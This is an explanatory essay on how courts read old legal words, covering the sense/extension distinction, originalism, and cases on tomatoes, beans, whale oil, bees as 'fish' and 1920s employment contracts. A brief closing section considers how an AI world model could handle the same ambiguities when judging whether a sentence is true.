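# Original meaning and evolving meaning in legal interpretation, and what an AI world model could take from them

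## The problem of old words in laws still in force

Legal interpretation is deciding what a legal text means and what follows from it in a particular case. Much of it concerns old texts. A law stays in force until someone with the authority repeals or amends it, and in the meantime people change how they talk, what they build, what they know and what they find acceptable.

In August 2026 a United States appeals court dismissed a challenge to the Trump administration's use of the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. The judges left open whether the Act allows this, ABC News reported in *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reports that the case was moot because the government had deported the challengers without invoking the Act. The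 Act covers, among other things, an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government, and nobody can ask the Congress of 1798 what it would have counted as one.

### Statutes, constitutions, precedents and canons

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and judges then have to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), the prevailing American view is that judges' task is to interpret the law that Congress made and not to make law themselves. The Service is the research staff of the US Congress. A by-law is a local rule that a town council or similar body makes under powers a statute gives it.

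A constitution ranks above both. It sets up the branches of government and usually lists basic rights. The US Constitution, written in 1787, is the oldest federal constitution in existence, according to GovInfo, the federal government's document service. American courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with it. A town council can rewrite its by-law at the next meeting, but amending the Constitution is very hard because it takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Since people can hardly ever change the words, some will argue for reading them differently. Much of the pressure to let constitutional meaning change comes from this difficulty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Modes of Constitutional Interpretation* (2018) explains.

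A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow or at least have to consider. The Supreme Court cites its own precedents more often than any other source of constitutional meaning, though the justices have considerable latitude in how broadly they read them. A precedent can give a word a legal meaning that speakers of the language never gave it. Once a high court has ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for some purpose, lower courts treat it as one, regardless of how botanists or cooks classify it.

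Canons are rules of thumb that courts use to choose between readings of a text. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes them as presumptions that a statute's text and context may rebut, and divides them into two groups. Semantic canons are presumptions about how people use language. Under *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), for example, a judge reads a word in the light of its neighbours. Substantive canons favour or disfavour an outcome. Under the rule of lenity, a judge resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The difference matters to anyone borrowing canons for use outside a courtroom, because researchers can check a semantic canon against how people actually write and read. They can't check the rule of lenity this way, because its purpose is to ensure that nobody goes to prison without fair warning,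 not to describe how people use language.

Canons also conflict with one another. When a qualifying phrase follows a list, one canon applies the phrase to every item and another applies it only to the last, and the Supreme Court has used both in different cases. Georgetown Law's *A Guide to Reading Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (2026) warns students that a canon supporting one reading often has an opposite that can defeat it.

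### Sense and extension

"Meaning" can refer to a word's sense or its extension, which change for different reasons. The *sense* is the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply to it, and the *extension* is the set of things that meet that condition. John Stuart Mill distinguished connotation from denotation, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished sense from reference, and Rudolf Carnap distinguished intension from extension. These distinctions differ in detail, but not in ways that matter much for law.

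The legal scholar Christopher Green illustrates the point in *Originalism and the Sense–Reference Distinction* (2006) with a table that has a single fork on it, in the north-east corner. An order to clear the forks from the northern half differs in sense from an order to clear them from the eastern half, but the two have the same extension, because a waiter who obeys either one takes away the same fork. If a second fork is added in the south-east corner, the first order still covers one fork and the second now covers both, although neither order has changed its meaning.

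Green, following Carnap, treats the sense of an expression as determining a function from states of the world to sets of things. If *f* is the function for "forks on the eastern half of the table" and *w* is an arrangement of the table, then the extension, the set of forks the expression picks out, is *f*(*w*). To carry out the order, the waiter needs to know both what the words mean and where the forks are. An extension can therefore change for two reasons. The world may change, so that the same *f* receives a new *w*, or speakers may over time start to use the word for a different condition, which replaces *f*. Linguists call the second kind of change *semantic drift*.

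### One by-law and four kinds of change

Suppose that in 1880 a town council passed this by-law: "No carriage holding poisonous or unseemly goods may stop on the bridge." The example is invented and resembles the "No vehicles in the park" sign that law students have argued about for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), that puzzle has lasted because a rule that looks so simple raises most of the difficulties of reading statutes.

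Suppose the townspeople of 1880 used "carriage" for any wheeled vehicle that moves people or goods along a road. Over the next century the meaning narrows, until nearly everyone in the town uses the word for a passenger coach on a train. Carts still cross the bridge, but a constable who reads the by-law in the newer sense will conclude that no cart can ever break it, and that nothing else can either, since the bridge has no rails. His mistake is about language, so to correct it he needs old newspapers and dictionaries that show how people used the word in 1880, not a closer look at the carts.

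Around 1900, the first motor vans reach the town. No councillor of 1880 had a van in mind, but a van could still be a "carriage", because the sense of the word is a condition and not a list of known vehicles. A van has wheels and moves goods along a road, so if that is all the condition requires, the word's extension grows to include vans while its sense stays the same. The difficulty is in stating the old condition exactly. If it included being drawn by an animal, vans fall outside it. Records from a time when nearly every carriage was horse-drawn may not show whether the horse was part of the word's meaning or just a common feature of carriages.

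The word "poisonous" raises a different problem. Suppose a carter stops on the bridge in 1880 with barrels of a cleaning solvent that everyone takes to be harmless. Fifty years later, chemists show that its fumes destroy the liver. The word's meaning and the solvent are unchanged, so the solvent was already poisonous in 1880 and the carter broke the by-law without anyone knowing. Since only knowledge has changed, interpreters should go by the best evidence now available, even where it contradicts what the council believed. Green builds a theory of constitutional interpretation on this division of labour and calls it the Theory of Original Sinn, a pun on Frege's German word for sense. Lawmakers have authority over the sense of their words, and later interpreters assess the facts. The lawmakers' own view of the facts deserves weight in proportion to the care and reasoning behind it, but it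 does not bind anyone.

(No decent court would now fine the carter's estate. But that is a point about fairness in punishment. It gives no reason to think that the solvent was safe.)

"Unseemly" is the awkward one. In 1880 the townspeople are scandalised by an open cart of ladies' underclothes and think nothing of a cart of slaughtered pigs. By 1980 they feel the reverse. Whether the by-law now covers different goods depends on what condition the council laid down, and there are at least three candidates:

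- Goods that offended the people of 1880. The extension then stays with the underclothes for good.
- Goods that offend the public at the time when the carriage stops. Public opinion is then one of the facts that go into the function, and the extension follows it with no change in sense.
- Goods that really are improper, whatever anyone thinks. A shift in opinion is then at most evidence, and either generation may have been wrong, as the chemists of 1880 were about the solvent.

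People in 1880 could have used the word in any of these senses, so even a perfect dictionary from that year might not settle which reading is right. Somebody has to judge what kind of standard the council set, and whose opinion it made decisive. A canon of interpretation can sometimes narrow the problem. Because "unseemly" appears next to "poisonous", a judge might take it to mean goods that sicken passers-by, such as rotting offal. The word would then not cover the underclothes, and most of the moral question would not arise.

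A careful lawyer who was asked whether the by-law's meaning has evolved would therefore want to know which word the questioner had in mind and what had happened to it. Debate over the US Constitution has often lacked that care. Green finds an example in a pair of Supreme Court cases from 2005, in which Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens took opposite sides but shared the premise that the outcomes of constitutional cases can properly change only if constitutional meaning changes. Scalia held that the meaning cannot change and inferred that the outcomes cannot, while Stevens held that the outcomes can change and inferred that the meaning can. The examples of the motor van and the solvent show that the premise is false. Green adds that Scalia elsewhere accepted changing outcomes where a provision refers to another body of law that itself changes.

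The distinction between sense and extension does not settle every case, however. Green admits that some philosophers reject it, and he quotes a warning from Jeffrey Goldsworthy, a scholar of Australian constitutional law, that it is very difficult to apply in many cases and perhaps impossible in some. The van's missing horse is a small example of the difficulty.

### Two schools of constitutional interpretation

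Originalism is a family of views holding that a constitutional text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted (the fixation thesis) and that this meaning ought to bind those who apply the text (the constraint principle). Its defenders argue that a law needs a settled meaning until someone formally amends it, and that a fixed meaning keeps judges from deciding cases by their own politics. Critics reply that the historical record is patchy and contradictory, that judges make poor historians, and that the founding generation could not have imagined many modern situations.

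In the 1970s and early 1980s, originalists mostly looked for the intentions of the framers, the people who drafted the Constitution. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued for this approach, and Edwin Meese, attorney general under President Reagan, called for a "Jurisprudence of Original Intention" in his *Speech to the American Bar Association*. But a constitution has many authors, who may have wanted different things, and the public read and ratified the text, not their private hopes. In June 1986 Scalia, then still an appeals judge, told a conference that originalists ought to campaign to change the label from original intent to original meaning. Original public meaning is what a legal text communicated to the public when it was adopted. Solum (2019), in *Originalism Versus Living Constitutionalism*, treats the search for this meaning as the dominant form of originalism since the mid-1980s,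 while Snyder (2026), in *How "History" Became Central at the Supreme Court*, places the turn to it in the 1990s. Snyder also describes originalism as the dominant framework of the Court's present majority. Fallon (2021), in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, grants that "two Senators" has always meant two, but argues that the founding generation frequently disagreed on the points people actually litigate, and that where they disagreed there is no single original meaning to find.

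The word "originalism" has itself changed meaning. Paul Brest, a critic of the school, appears to have coined it in a 1980 article, where he defined it as giving binding authority to the text of the Constitution or the intentions of its adopters. Scholars now mostly use the word for something else. Solum comments that Brest's definition governs how we read Brest's article but not how people use the word today, and "carriage" needed the same treatment.

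Living constitutionalism is the family of views that the content of constitutional law can and should change, without formal amendment, as circumstances and values change. The phrase "living constitution" goes back at least to a congressional speech of 1837, and a 1927 book by Howard Lee McBain made it popular. The best-known judicial advocate of living constitutionalism in the 1980s was Justice William Brennan, who accepted the framers' fundamental principles but not their "precise, at times anachronistic, contours". Justice William Rehnquist, who opposed the idea, had pointed out in 1976 that the phrase covers two practices. In the first, which he accepted, judges apply the framers' general language to changing circumstances. In the second, judges replace the values in the text with others because the elected branches have failed to act. In the bridge example, the first kind of judge would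 fine the driver of a van full of arsenic, and the second kind would fine the driver of a van full of noisy geese.

Solum thinks that describing the dispute as a fixed constitution against a changing one misses what divides the two sides. An originalist can accept new free-speech doctrine for the internet, because it applies an old text to new facts. Many constitutional phrases are also vague enough to leave several answers open, so judges must engage in what scholars call *construction*, giving the text a legal effect that its linguistic meaning does not fully determine.

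### The same choices for an AI

These choices arise even without a judge. Some AI systems may come to have a world model, a learned representation of how the world is, that people can use to find out how probable a statement is. The Scientist AI proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describes a system of roughly this kind. Suppose someone asks such a system for the probability that a sentence from an 1880 newspaper is true: "The carriage on the bridge held nothing poisonous". If the load was the solvent, the sentence is false, though every reader at the time would have believed it. If the system takes "carriage" in the railway sense, it will be answering a question about a train. And if the reporter had written "unseemly" instead of "poisonous", the answer would depend on whose standards count. Any single probability depends on how these questions are answered,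 whether or not anyone chose the answers. A court has to settle on one reading to decide the case, while a historian, as Snyder observes, may conclude that the evidence is inconclusive. A system that deals in probabilities could do as the historian does and spread its belief over several readings.

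## Ordinary or technical sense: whose usage counts

Different groups can use the same word in different senses at the same time. A botanist and a grocer may have different criteria for what counts as a "fruit", and both may be right about how their own colleagues use the word. Lawyers call a word with a special meaning in a trade, a science or the law a *term of art*. A word's *ordinary meaning* is what it conveys to a competent general speaker in the context where it is used. When the technical and ordinary meanings differ, a court has to decide whose usage counts, even if the law is only a week old.

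### Tomatoes at the port of New York

The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). In 1886 the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies through New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on "vegetables, in their natural state", while "fruits, green, ripe or dried" came in free. Edward Hedden, the port's customs collector, charged the vegetable duty. The family paid under protest and sued in 1887 to get their money back.

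At the trial the importers' lawyer read out the definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables" from three dictionaries: Webster's, Worcester's and the Imperial. He then called two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for thirty years, and asked them whether the words had any special meaning in trade. One knew of none. The other replied that the definitions were correct as far as they went, and added that traders applied "fruit" only to plants, or parts of plants, that contain the seeds. This gave the importers little help, because it made seeds necessary for being a fruit but left open whether they were enough.

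The lawyers then read from dictionaries. The importers' side read the definition of "tomato". The government's side read "pea", "egg plant", "cucumber", "squash" and "pepper", presumably because botanists class all of these as fruits but shoppers call them vegetables. The importers' side then read "potato", "turnip", "parsnip", "cauliflower", "cabbage", "carrot" and "bean". Neither side offered anything else, and the judge directed a verdict for the collector.

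Justice Horace Gray, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, upheld it. Since nobody had shown a special trade meaning, he gave the words their ordinary one. Judges take "judicial notice" of ordinary meaning, accepting it without proof because they speak the language. They may consult dictionaries, but "only as aids to the memory and understanding of the court" and not as evidence. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Northern District of California followed him on this in 1896 in *In re Wise*, a dispute about Zante currants. Gray granted that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine. But buyers and sellers of food, he wrote, call it a vegetable. People grow tomatoes in kitchen gardens and usually eat them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, whereas they generally eat fruit as dessert.

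This would be a bad definition, because rhubarb baked in a pie would count as a fruit. Gray's "usually" and "generally" suggest that he meant it as a clue to how people classify food. No witness had mentioned dinner, so the clue came from the justices' own experience of eating and talking. Relying on that experience is tolerable for a ten-year-old statute, but judges reading one from 1787 would have no memory of how people spoke then. They would depend on dictionaries and other records, whose reliability is a separate problem.

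*Nix* was about two groups of speakers using a word differently at the same time, though people often cite it as a case about words changing their meaning over time. Botanists and shoppers meant different things by "fruit", and neither meaning had drifted. One of the witnesses testified that the trade meanings of "fruit" and "vegetable" had not changed since March 1883, and Gray relied on this.

The tariff also required a choice that everyday speech does not. The U.S. Supreme Court had to class tomatoes, "considered as provisions", as either fruit or vegetables, because the importers either owed the duty or didn't. State legislatures have had more freedom in choosing state symbols. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893*, the tomato is the state vegetable of New Jersey and the state fruit of Tennessee, and Arkansas has made its pink tomato both.

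### The rule as a procedure

Taken together, the American cases give a procedure with three steps:

1. See whether the legislature defined the word. If it did, use the definition, however odd the result.
2. If it did not, see whether anyone has proved a settled trade or technical meaning. If so, use that.
3. Otherwise, give the word its ordinary meaning.

The second step puts the burden on whoever wants the special meaning. In *Sonn v. Magone*, an 1895 case about lentils and beans, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that this person must show a usage that was established in the trade and "definite, uniform, and general" when Congress passed the act. A local or personal usage does not count. So a court could reject the botanists' sense of "fruit" even if it was correct and appeared in every dictionary.

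The procedure makes sense as a guess about who was talking to whom. Merchants pay tariffs, so in an early customs case, *Cochrane v. Swartout*, the jury was instructed to read the words as merchants understood them. Judges have reasoned the same way about private contracts. In *Rogers v. Mechanics Ins. Co.*, an 1841 case in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts, Justice Joseph Story interpreted an insurance policy on the "outfits" and "catchings" of a whaling voyage. He started from ordinary usage but found that the witnesses had proved a special one. To whalemen, strips of blubber were already "catchings" once they lay on deck, or at least once the crew had stowed them below.

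### Bees under a definition of "fish"

California's endangered species law shows how far the first step can take a court from ordinary speech. The 1984 Act protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant" in danger of extinction. The list doesn't include insects, but in 2018 conservation groups asked the state's Fish and Game Commission to protect four species of bumble bee. The Commission agreed to consider the request, and the Almond Alliance and others sued.

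The Commission relied on section 45 of the state's Fish and Game Code, which defines "fish" as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or a part or egg of any of these. Legislators had added invertebrates and amphibians in 1969. Bumble bees are invertebrates, and the California Court of Appeal agreed in *Almond Alliance of Cal. v. Fish & Game Comm'n* (2022) that the Commission could list them.

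The definition alone did not settle the case, however. The judges first had to decide whether it applied to the 1984 Act. If it did, the word "amphibian" in the Act's list was redundant, since amphibians were already fish. The judges admitted this tension in their full opinion, which California Courts publishes, but they treated the canon against redundant words as a guide that other evidence of intent could outweigh. They then had to interpret "invertebrate". State agencies had told the governor in 1969 that the wider definition would help to manage starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking mostly of sea life. The growers' side wanted to limit the word to water animals.

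The deciding evidence was the Commission's 1980 listing of the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land and could only have been listed as a "fish". The legislature kept the existing listings when it passed the new Act in 1984. The judges concluded that lawmakers had accepted a land animal as a fish, and that the rest of the definition therefore could not be read as limited to water. They also had a duty to read conservation laws generously. There was respectable evidence on the other side. A state office had refused to approve the listing of butterflies in 1980, and the attorney general had written in 1998 that insects did not qualify. The judges gave his opinion no weight, partly because he had not mentioned section 45.

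Definitions are also made of words, so an interpreter who finds one may have to repeat the procedure for the words in it. Section 45 defines "fish" using the word "fish", so a reader still needs the word's ordinary sense to identify the first animal listed.

When the state's Supreme Court declined to review the case, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye warned that some people would take this as a ruling that bumble bees are fish. She wrote that her court was neither endorsing nor rejecting the Court of Appeal's analysis, and that context can show that a word in a statute has an unusual meaning "peculiar to that law". So "a bumble bee is a fish" may be true under California's endangered species law, but it is false in biology and in ordinary speech. The Court of Appeal itself said that fish, in everyday language, live in water.

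### Beans

Four years before *Nix*, the justices heard a dispute over white beans under the same tariff. The collector in New York first charged 20 percent on them as "garden seeds". The Treasury later dropped that classification but still sought 10 percent on them as "vegetables". The importers said the beans were simply "seeds" and free of duty.

In *Robertson v. Salomon*, a tariff case about beans, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that the article's commercial name was irrelevant and to exclude evidence of what people call beans when they eat them. In a tariff case, a court must first establish the commercial name and, if that doesn't settle the classification, turn to the common name. Beans and walnuts are both seeds in the language of botany, Justice Joseph Bradley wrote, but neither merchants nor ordinary people class them that way.

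The case then went back to the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York, where Judge Lacombe's opinion in *Salomon v. Robertson* shows how the rule can fail to give an answer. Merchants called the goods "beans", or more exactly "white medium beans". But the only "beans" in the tariff were inedible ones, such as castor beans, so the trade name didn't settle the classification. He then turned to everyday speech and found that it fitted both classes, because people call a bean a seed when they plant it and a vegetable when they eat it. The witnesses agreed that traders used "seed" and "vegetable" just as everyone else did.

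Neither the trade sense nor the ordinary sense was enough to decide between the two. Lacombe therefore went by what the beans were for, a test he thought the Supreme Court had implied. The importer had sworn on his customs form that they were exclusively for food, so he lost. Because the result depended on the purpose of the goods, more evidence about how New Yorkers talked would not have helped.

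### Whale oil, and words on their way out of the laboratory

An older New York case is harder, because the experts' usage was unsettled and later spread to the public. To protect buyers from contaminated oil, New York required inspectors to gauge and brand all "fish oil", and set a penalty of $25 a barrel for evading inspection. In 1818 an inspector, James Maurice, tried to collect the penalty from Samuel Judd, who had three barrels of uninspected whale oil. Judd answered that a whale is not a fish. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, his chief witness was Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator, who testified that a whale is "no more a fish than a man". The jury found for the inspector after fifteen minutes.

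A Baltimore newspaper headlined its story "A WHALE IS A FISH" and said the issue was whether whale oil is fish oil "or, in other words, whether a Whale is a Fish" (reprinted in Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?*, 2018). But those are two separate questions. Maurice's lawyers had brought evidence that people commonly used "fish oil" to include whale oil. If they did, the jurors could find for him without deciding whether a whale is a fish. The legislature soon passed a new law that limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused a new trial.

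In a summary of his book about the trial, the historian D. Graham Burnett (2009) describes four groups with a claim to know what a whale was, each with a plausible account: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen, and oil merchants. He also found that classification was a messy and contested science at the time, so Mitchill could not speak for a settled body of experts, whatever he told the jury. Replying to Burnett, the historian Benjamin Cohen thought it more surprising that anyone would have believed Mitchill than that the jury did not.

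New Yorkers may have used "fish" for any finned animal that lives in the sea. In that case whales were fish, and Mitchill's anatomical evidence was irrelevant. Or they may have meant whatever natural kind cod and herring belong to, and left investigators to find its boundaries. In that case whales had never been fish, and the public was wrong about them in the same way that the townspeople of 1880 were wrong about the solvent on the bridge. On either account, people would call a whale a fish until someone told them otherwise. The jurors reached their verdict in fifteen minutes after they had been told, which favours the first account a little. But they may simply have distrusted Mitchill, or decided the case on the term "fish oil" alone.

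The naturalists' usage slowly prevailed. An encyclopaedia of the 1830s and 1840s classed whales as mammals and noted that whaling ships still reported cargoes of three or four "fish". In *Moby-Dick* (1851), Herman Melville has his narrator take the whalemen's side. By 1902, a federal appeals court stated flatly that neither the seal nor the whale is a fish. For some decades in between, a court looking for a single ordinary meaning of "fish" would have found that some people deferred to science and others to sailors. The third step in the procedure can't resolve such a case, because it works only when competent general speakers share a usage.

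The phrase "fish oil" changed even more slowly than "fish". In the 1902 case, importers wanted to bring in cod oil duty-free and had evidence that the oil trade did not call it "fish oil". But in the tariff of 1897 Congress had taxed "seal, herring, whale, and other fish oil", and the Second Circuit (1902) pointed out that nobody following zoology or trade usage would have written that. The judges therefore read the phrase as people outside the trade would. A trade witness had conceded that any outsider would call every oil made from fish "fish oil".

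That result qualifies the second step. Even good evidence of a trade meaning can fail if the wording of the law shows that its drafters were not using it. The result also points to the difficulty that many laws have mixed audiences, which the procedure mostly hides. A tariff, for example, affects importers, customs officers and shopkeepers. This caused no trouble in *Nix* because buyers and sellers agreed about tomatoes. In the bee case, biologists and Commission staff knew about section 45, but a farmer who read only the endangered species law would have had no reason to think that "fish" might include bees. A court can decide the case by picking one audience, even though the others were reading the same words.

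### "A tomato is a vegetable"

Knowing that a speaker is a botanist is not enough to know which sense of "vegetable" she is using. At work, she will probably say it is false that a tomato is a vegetable, if she takes that to imply that it is not a fruit. The tomato develops from the flower and holds the seeds, which is all that her sense of "fruit" requires. She might also say it is true, in the old broad sense of "vegetable" that covers anything in the plant kingdom, although few people would bother to say so about a tomato. At lunch, she may ask for more vegetables and expect tomatoes.

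The cook will say that it is true. He sorts food by flavour and by its place in the meal, so the botanist's facts, which he may know well, do not make his answer wrong. A recipe for sweet tomato jam might make him hesitate, because the boundaries of his category are vague.

For the customs officer in New York in 1886, "a tomato is a vegetable" was true under the Tariff Act, so the cargo was subject to a 10 percent duty. He agreed with the cook, but for a different reason. The ordinary meanings of "fruit" and "vegetable" applied because Congress had defined neither word and nobody could prove that either had a special meaning in the trade. If the Act had defined "fruit" as the seed-bearing part of any plant, he would have had to call the sentence false and let the tomatoes in free, although the cook could still have treated them as vegetables.

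## Reading a word as it was used when the law was passed

Justice Gray relied on his own knowledge of English to read the tomato tariff, but judges today can't do that with a law from 1866 or 1925. They have to decide whether to read its words as people used them then or as people use them now, and American courts normally choose the earlier usage. *The Fixation Thesis* (Solum, 2015) defends the idea behind that choice at length. Solum begins with private letters and recipes rather than constitutions, because people who argue about constitutions tend to reason towards the results they want.

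### What a thirteenth-century letter means

In a thirteenth-century letter, "deer" may refer to a cow or a pig, because in Middle English the word meant a beast of any kind. A reader who assumes the modern meaning has made a factual mistake about language. Someone could make the same mistake on reading that a sixteenth-century king of France travelled with "satellites", which then meant bodyguards.

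Solum explains the mistake by looking at how writers convey meaning. They rely partly on conventions about what words mean and how sentences fit together, and they can only use conventions that already exist. A lecturer in 2013 could not have drawn on the English of 2089. Writers also rely on context they share with their readers. The same sentence may mean one thing from a baron preparing for war and another from a bishop preparing for a church assembly. This shared context can't include events that haven't happened yet. Americans who read the proposed Constitution in 1787 knew about the Revolution but not about the Civil War. Since both the conventions and the context belong to a particular time, Solum concludes that the content of a communication is fixed when it takes place. He sees no reason why laws should be different, and he argues that anyone who thinks they are must explain how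 a law communicates anything.

The fixation thesis applies this idea to the Constitution. It holds that interpreters are looking for the text's "communicative content", which has not changed since each provision was drafted and ratified. This term is narrower than "meaning", which can also refer to how a law applies, as when someone asks what free speech means for her defamation suit, or to what the drafters meant to achieve. Whether "arms" in the Second Amendment meant weapons or limbs is a question about communicative content. Because the thesis fixes only this content, it allows old words to apply to new things. It also doesn't imply that judges must obey the old content, since a text can have a meaning but no legal force, as the constitution of the Confederate States does today. The claim that judges must obey it is a separate one, called the constraint principle.

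People's beliefs about a text can also change while its content stays the same. Solum imagines an eighteenth-century recipe written when "kale" meant radishes. A modern cook who learns this corrects her belief about the recipe, which meant radishes all along. If she still chooses to use what we now call kale, she is no longer following the recipe.

### "Domestic violence"

The standard constitutional example comes from Article IV, which requires the United States to protect each state against invasion and, if the state's legislature asks (or its governor, when the legislature cannot meet), "against domestic Violence". People now use the phrase almost exclusively for violence within a family. Solum says it originally meant roughly violence within a state, and he treats the family reading as the same kind of mistake as the one in the antlers example. He took the example from the legal scholar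 Jack Balkin, who argues that if the modern sense governed, the federal government's duties would have changed completely without anybody deciding to change them.

The example is persuasive partly because it is so easy. Another scholar, Michael Dorf, points out that any competent reader of modern English can tell from the surrounding words that the clause concerns civil conflict. Solum replies, fairly, that Dorf is describing how we discover the old meaning, which is no objection to the claim that the clause still has it. But the example is a weak test because nobody would misread the clause.

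Mark Stein (2009), in *The Domestic Violence Clause in "New Originalist" Theory*, makes a more damaging criticism, which is that the clause's original meaning is unclear. Balkin gives it as "riots" or "insurrections". But those may only have been the cases people expected, and the words may have meant any violence inside a state. In that case the clause covered wife-beating from the start, though nobody in 1787 thought of using it that way. Some evidence against the narrowest reading comes from the Constitutional Convention, where the southern states, worried about slave revolts, tried to replace "domestic violence" with "insurrections" and lost by six votes to five. Solum answered on his blog that the clause is about protecting states, and that a state may not need protection from what one spouse does to another. Stein notes that a riot can also consist of private violence. He admits that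 he doesn't know which reading is right, and suspects that if any policy depended on it, he would prefer the one that suited his politics.

The household sense of "domestic" is also old. Stein quotes an edition of Samuel Johnson's dictionary that defines the word both as "belonging to the house" and as "not foreign". The main change since then is that the two-word phrase has become a set expression for one kind of crime. A judge with a perfect record of founding-era usage would still need context to choose between the two senses, much as a reader today does.

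Stein also imagines a history in which the Supreme Court gradually stretches the clause from insurrections to gang warfare, then to street crime, and finally to assaults in the home, as the public comes to see each as a matter for federal help. By the end, the household reading no longer looks absurd. Solum accepts that this could happen, but says that only the legal effect of the clause would have changed. He wrote in an earlier paper that if the Court declared that the phrase meant spouse abuse, its authority would not make the claim true. Stein thinks that once everyone has accepted the new legal meaning, the words have gained a second linguistic meaning alongside the first.

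He adds that Solum makes his argument easier by using only silly examples. Suppose the Federalists of the 1790s were right that "freedom of the press" originally allowed the government to prosecute its critics for seditious libel. Everyone now reads the phrase more broadly. Many people would say its meaning has changed for the better, and would deny that they are misreading eighteenth-century English.

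Much of this last disagreement is about what to call "the meaning", and Solum can keep his thesis by using the word for what the text first communicated. Stein's question about generality is harder to dismiss. An interpreter can look at usage from the right date and still not know whether the old sense was "insurrection" or "violence inside a state", just as the records of 1880 may not show whether a "carriage" needed a horse.

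### A truck driver's "contract of employment"

The modern reading was natural in the Supreme Court case *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), unlike in the domestic violence example. Dominic Oliveira drove for New Prime, an interstate trucking company, under an agreement that called him an independent contractor and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator. He brought a class action claiming that the company denied its drivers lawful wages. New Prime asked the court to order arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925.

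The Act has an exception for "contracts of employment" of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". Both sides agreed that the drivers were workers of this kind, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court. The justices first held that a court, not the arbitrator, must decide whether the exception applies. They then had to decide whether a contractor's agreement is a contract of employment.

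To a modern reader, an independent contractor's agreement probably isn't a contract of employment. Employment is what employees have, and businesses often hire contractors specifically to avoid employing them. New Prime argued for this reading. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, asked what the phrase had meant in 1925 and found that it had meant any agreement to perform work. The phrase was not yet a term of art. Dictionaries of the period treated "employment" as more or less a synonym for "work", and legal authorities of the time provided no evidence that a contract of employment had to create a formal employer-employee relationship. Gorsuch also noted that Congress had used the word "workers" nearby, which easily includes contractors, rather than "employees".

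The company had several answers:

- By 1925 lawyers already distinguished an "employee" from an "independent contractor". The Court replied that "employee" and "employment" share a root but developed at different times and in partly different ways.
- Courts of the early twentieth century sometimes used "contracts of employment" for agreements between employers and employees. This, the Court said, did nothing to show that the phrase excluded contractors.
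- "Workers" stands beside "seamen" and "railroad employees", who in 1925 were supposedly all employees. The Court doubted this, because there was evidence that even they could be contractors at the time.
- Congress passed the Act to overcome judges' hostility to arbitration. But judges, the Court held, may not "pave over bumpy statutory texts" to advance a policy.

The point about the early court cases applies to other disputes too. If a word has a broad sense, people will often use it for things that also fit the narrow one. So old documents that call an employee's contract a "contract of employment" fit both readings, however many of them there are. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher needs a document that uses the phrase for a contractor's agreement, or one whose author refuses to use it that way.

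The Court gave two reasons for preferring the usage of 1925. Judges who give old words new meanings would risk amending a statute without following the procedure the Constitution prescribes, and they would risk upsetting people who had relied on the law as it stood. The second reason is rather weak in this case. Oliveira and New Prime made their agreement in modern English, and it is unlikely that either had looked up what the words meant in the 1920s. If anyone had relied on a meaning, it was probably the company's lawyers, who had relied on the new one. Both reasons concern what judges may do and how they should treat the public, whereas Solum's argument about the letter would hold even for a reader with no power over anyone.

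Oliveira won 8–0, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh taking no part, according to SCOTUSblog's *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the opinion but wrote separately that Congress can also choose words meant to apply to changing circumstances.

### "Money" in 1937

Seven months earlier, the justices had split five to four in *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), which FindLaw publishes with the dissent. The Railroad Retirement Tax Act of 1937 taxes "any form of money remuneration" that railroads pay their employees. Some railroads had begun to pay partly in stock options, which let an employee buy company shares at a set price, and the Court had to decide whether those options were taxable. Both the majority and the dissent cited dictionaries from the period when the law was passed.

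Gorsuch, again writing for the majority, said no. He relied mainly on dictionaries and court cases from about 1937, as SCOTUSblog reports, and took "money" to mean a medium of exchange. People rarely use stock that way. The government cited a wider definition from the *Oxford English Dictionary* that includes any property convertible into money. Gorsuch objected that baseball cards and snow globes would then be money too.

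Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, called this a war of 1930s dictionaries and was not confident that anyone could win it. He found the wider sense in three dictionaries from 1933. He also thought the narrow sense fit paychecks poorly, since shoppers can't hand them to a grocery store cashier. About half of the employees in the companies' plan had exercised their options through an agent, who bought the shares, sold them at once and put the proceeds in the employee's bank account. For those employees, an option looked much like a paycheck. Breyer also thought it would make no sense for an executive to leave out the stock if a mortgage form asked how much money he or she had made last year.

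In a 1938 regulation, the tax authorities said that the Act covered payment in things used in place of money, such as "scrip". The two sides also disagreed about what that word meant. Breyer cited dictionaries of the period in which scrip could mean a certificate of shares. Gorsuch answered that its ordinary meaning was a voucher for the company store.

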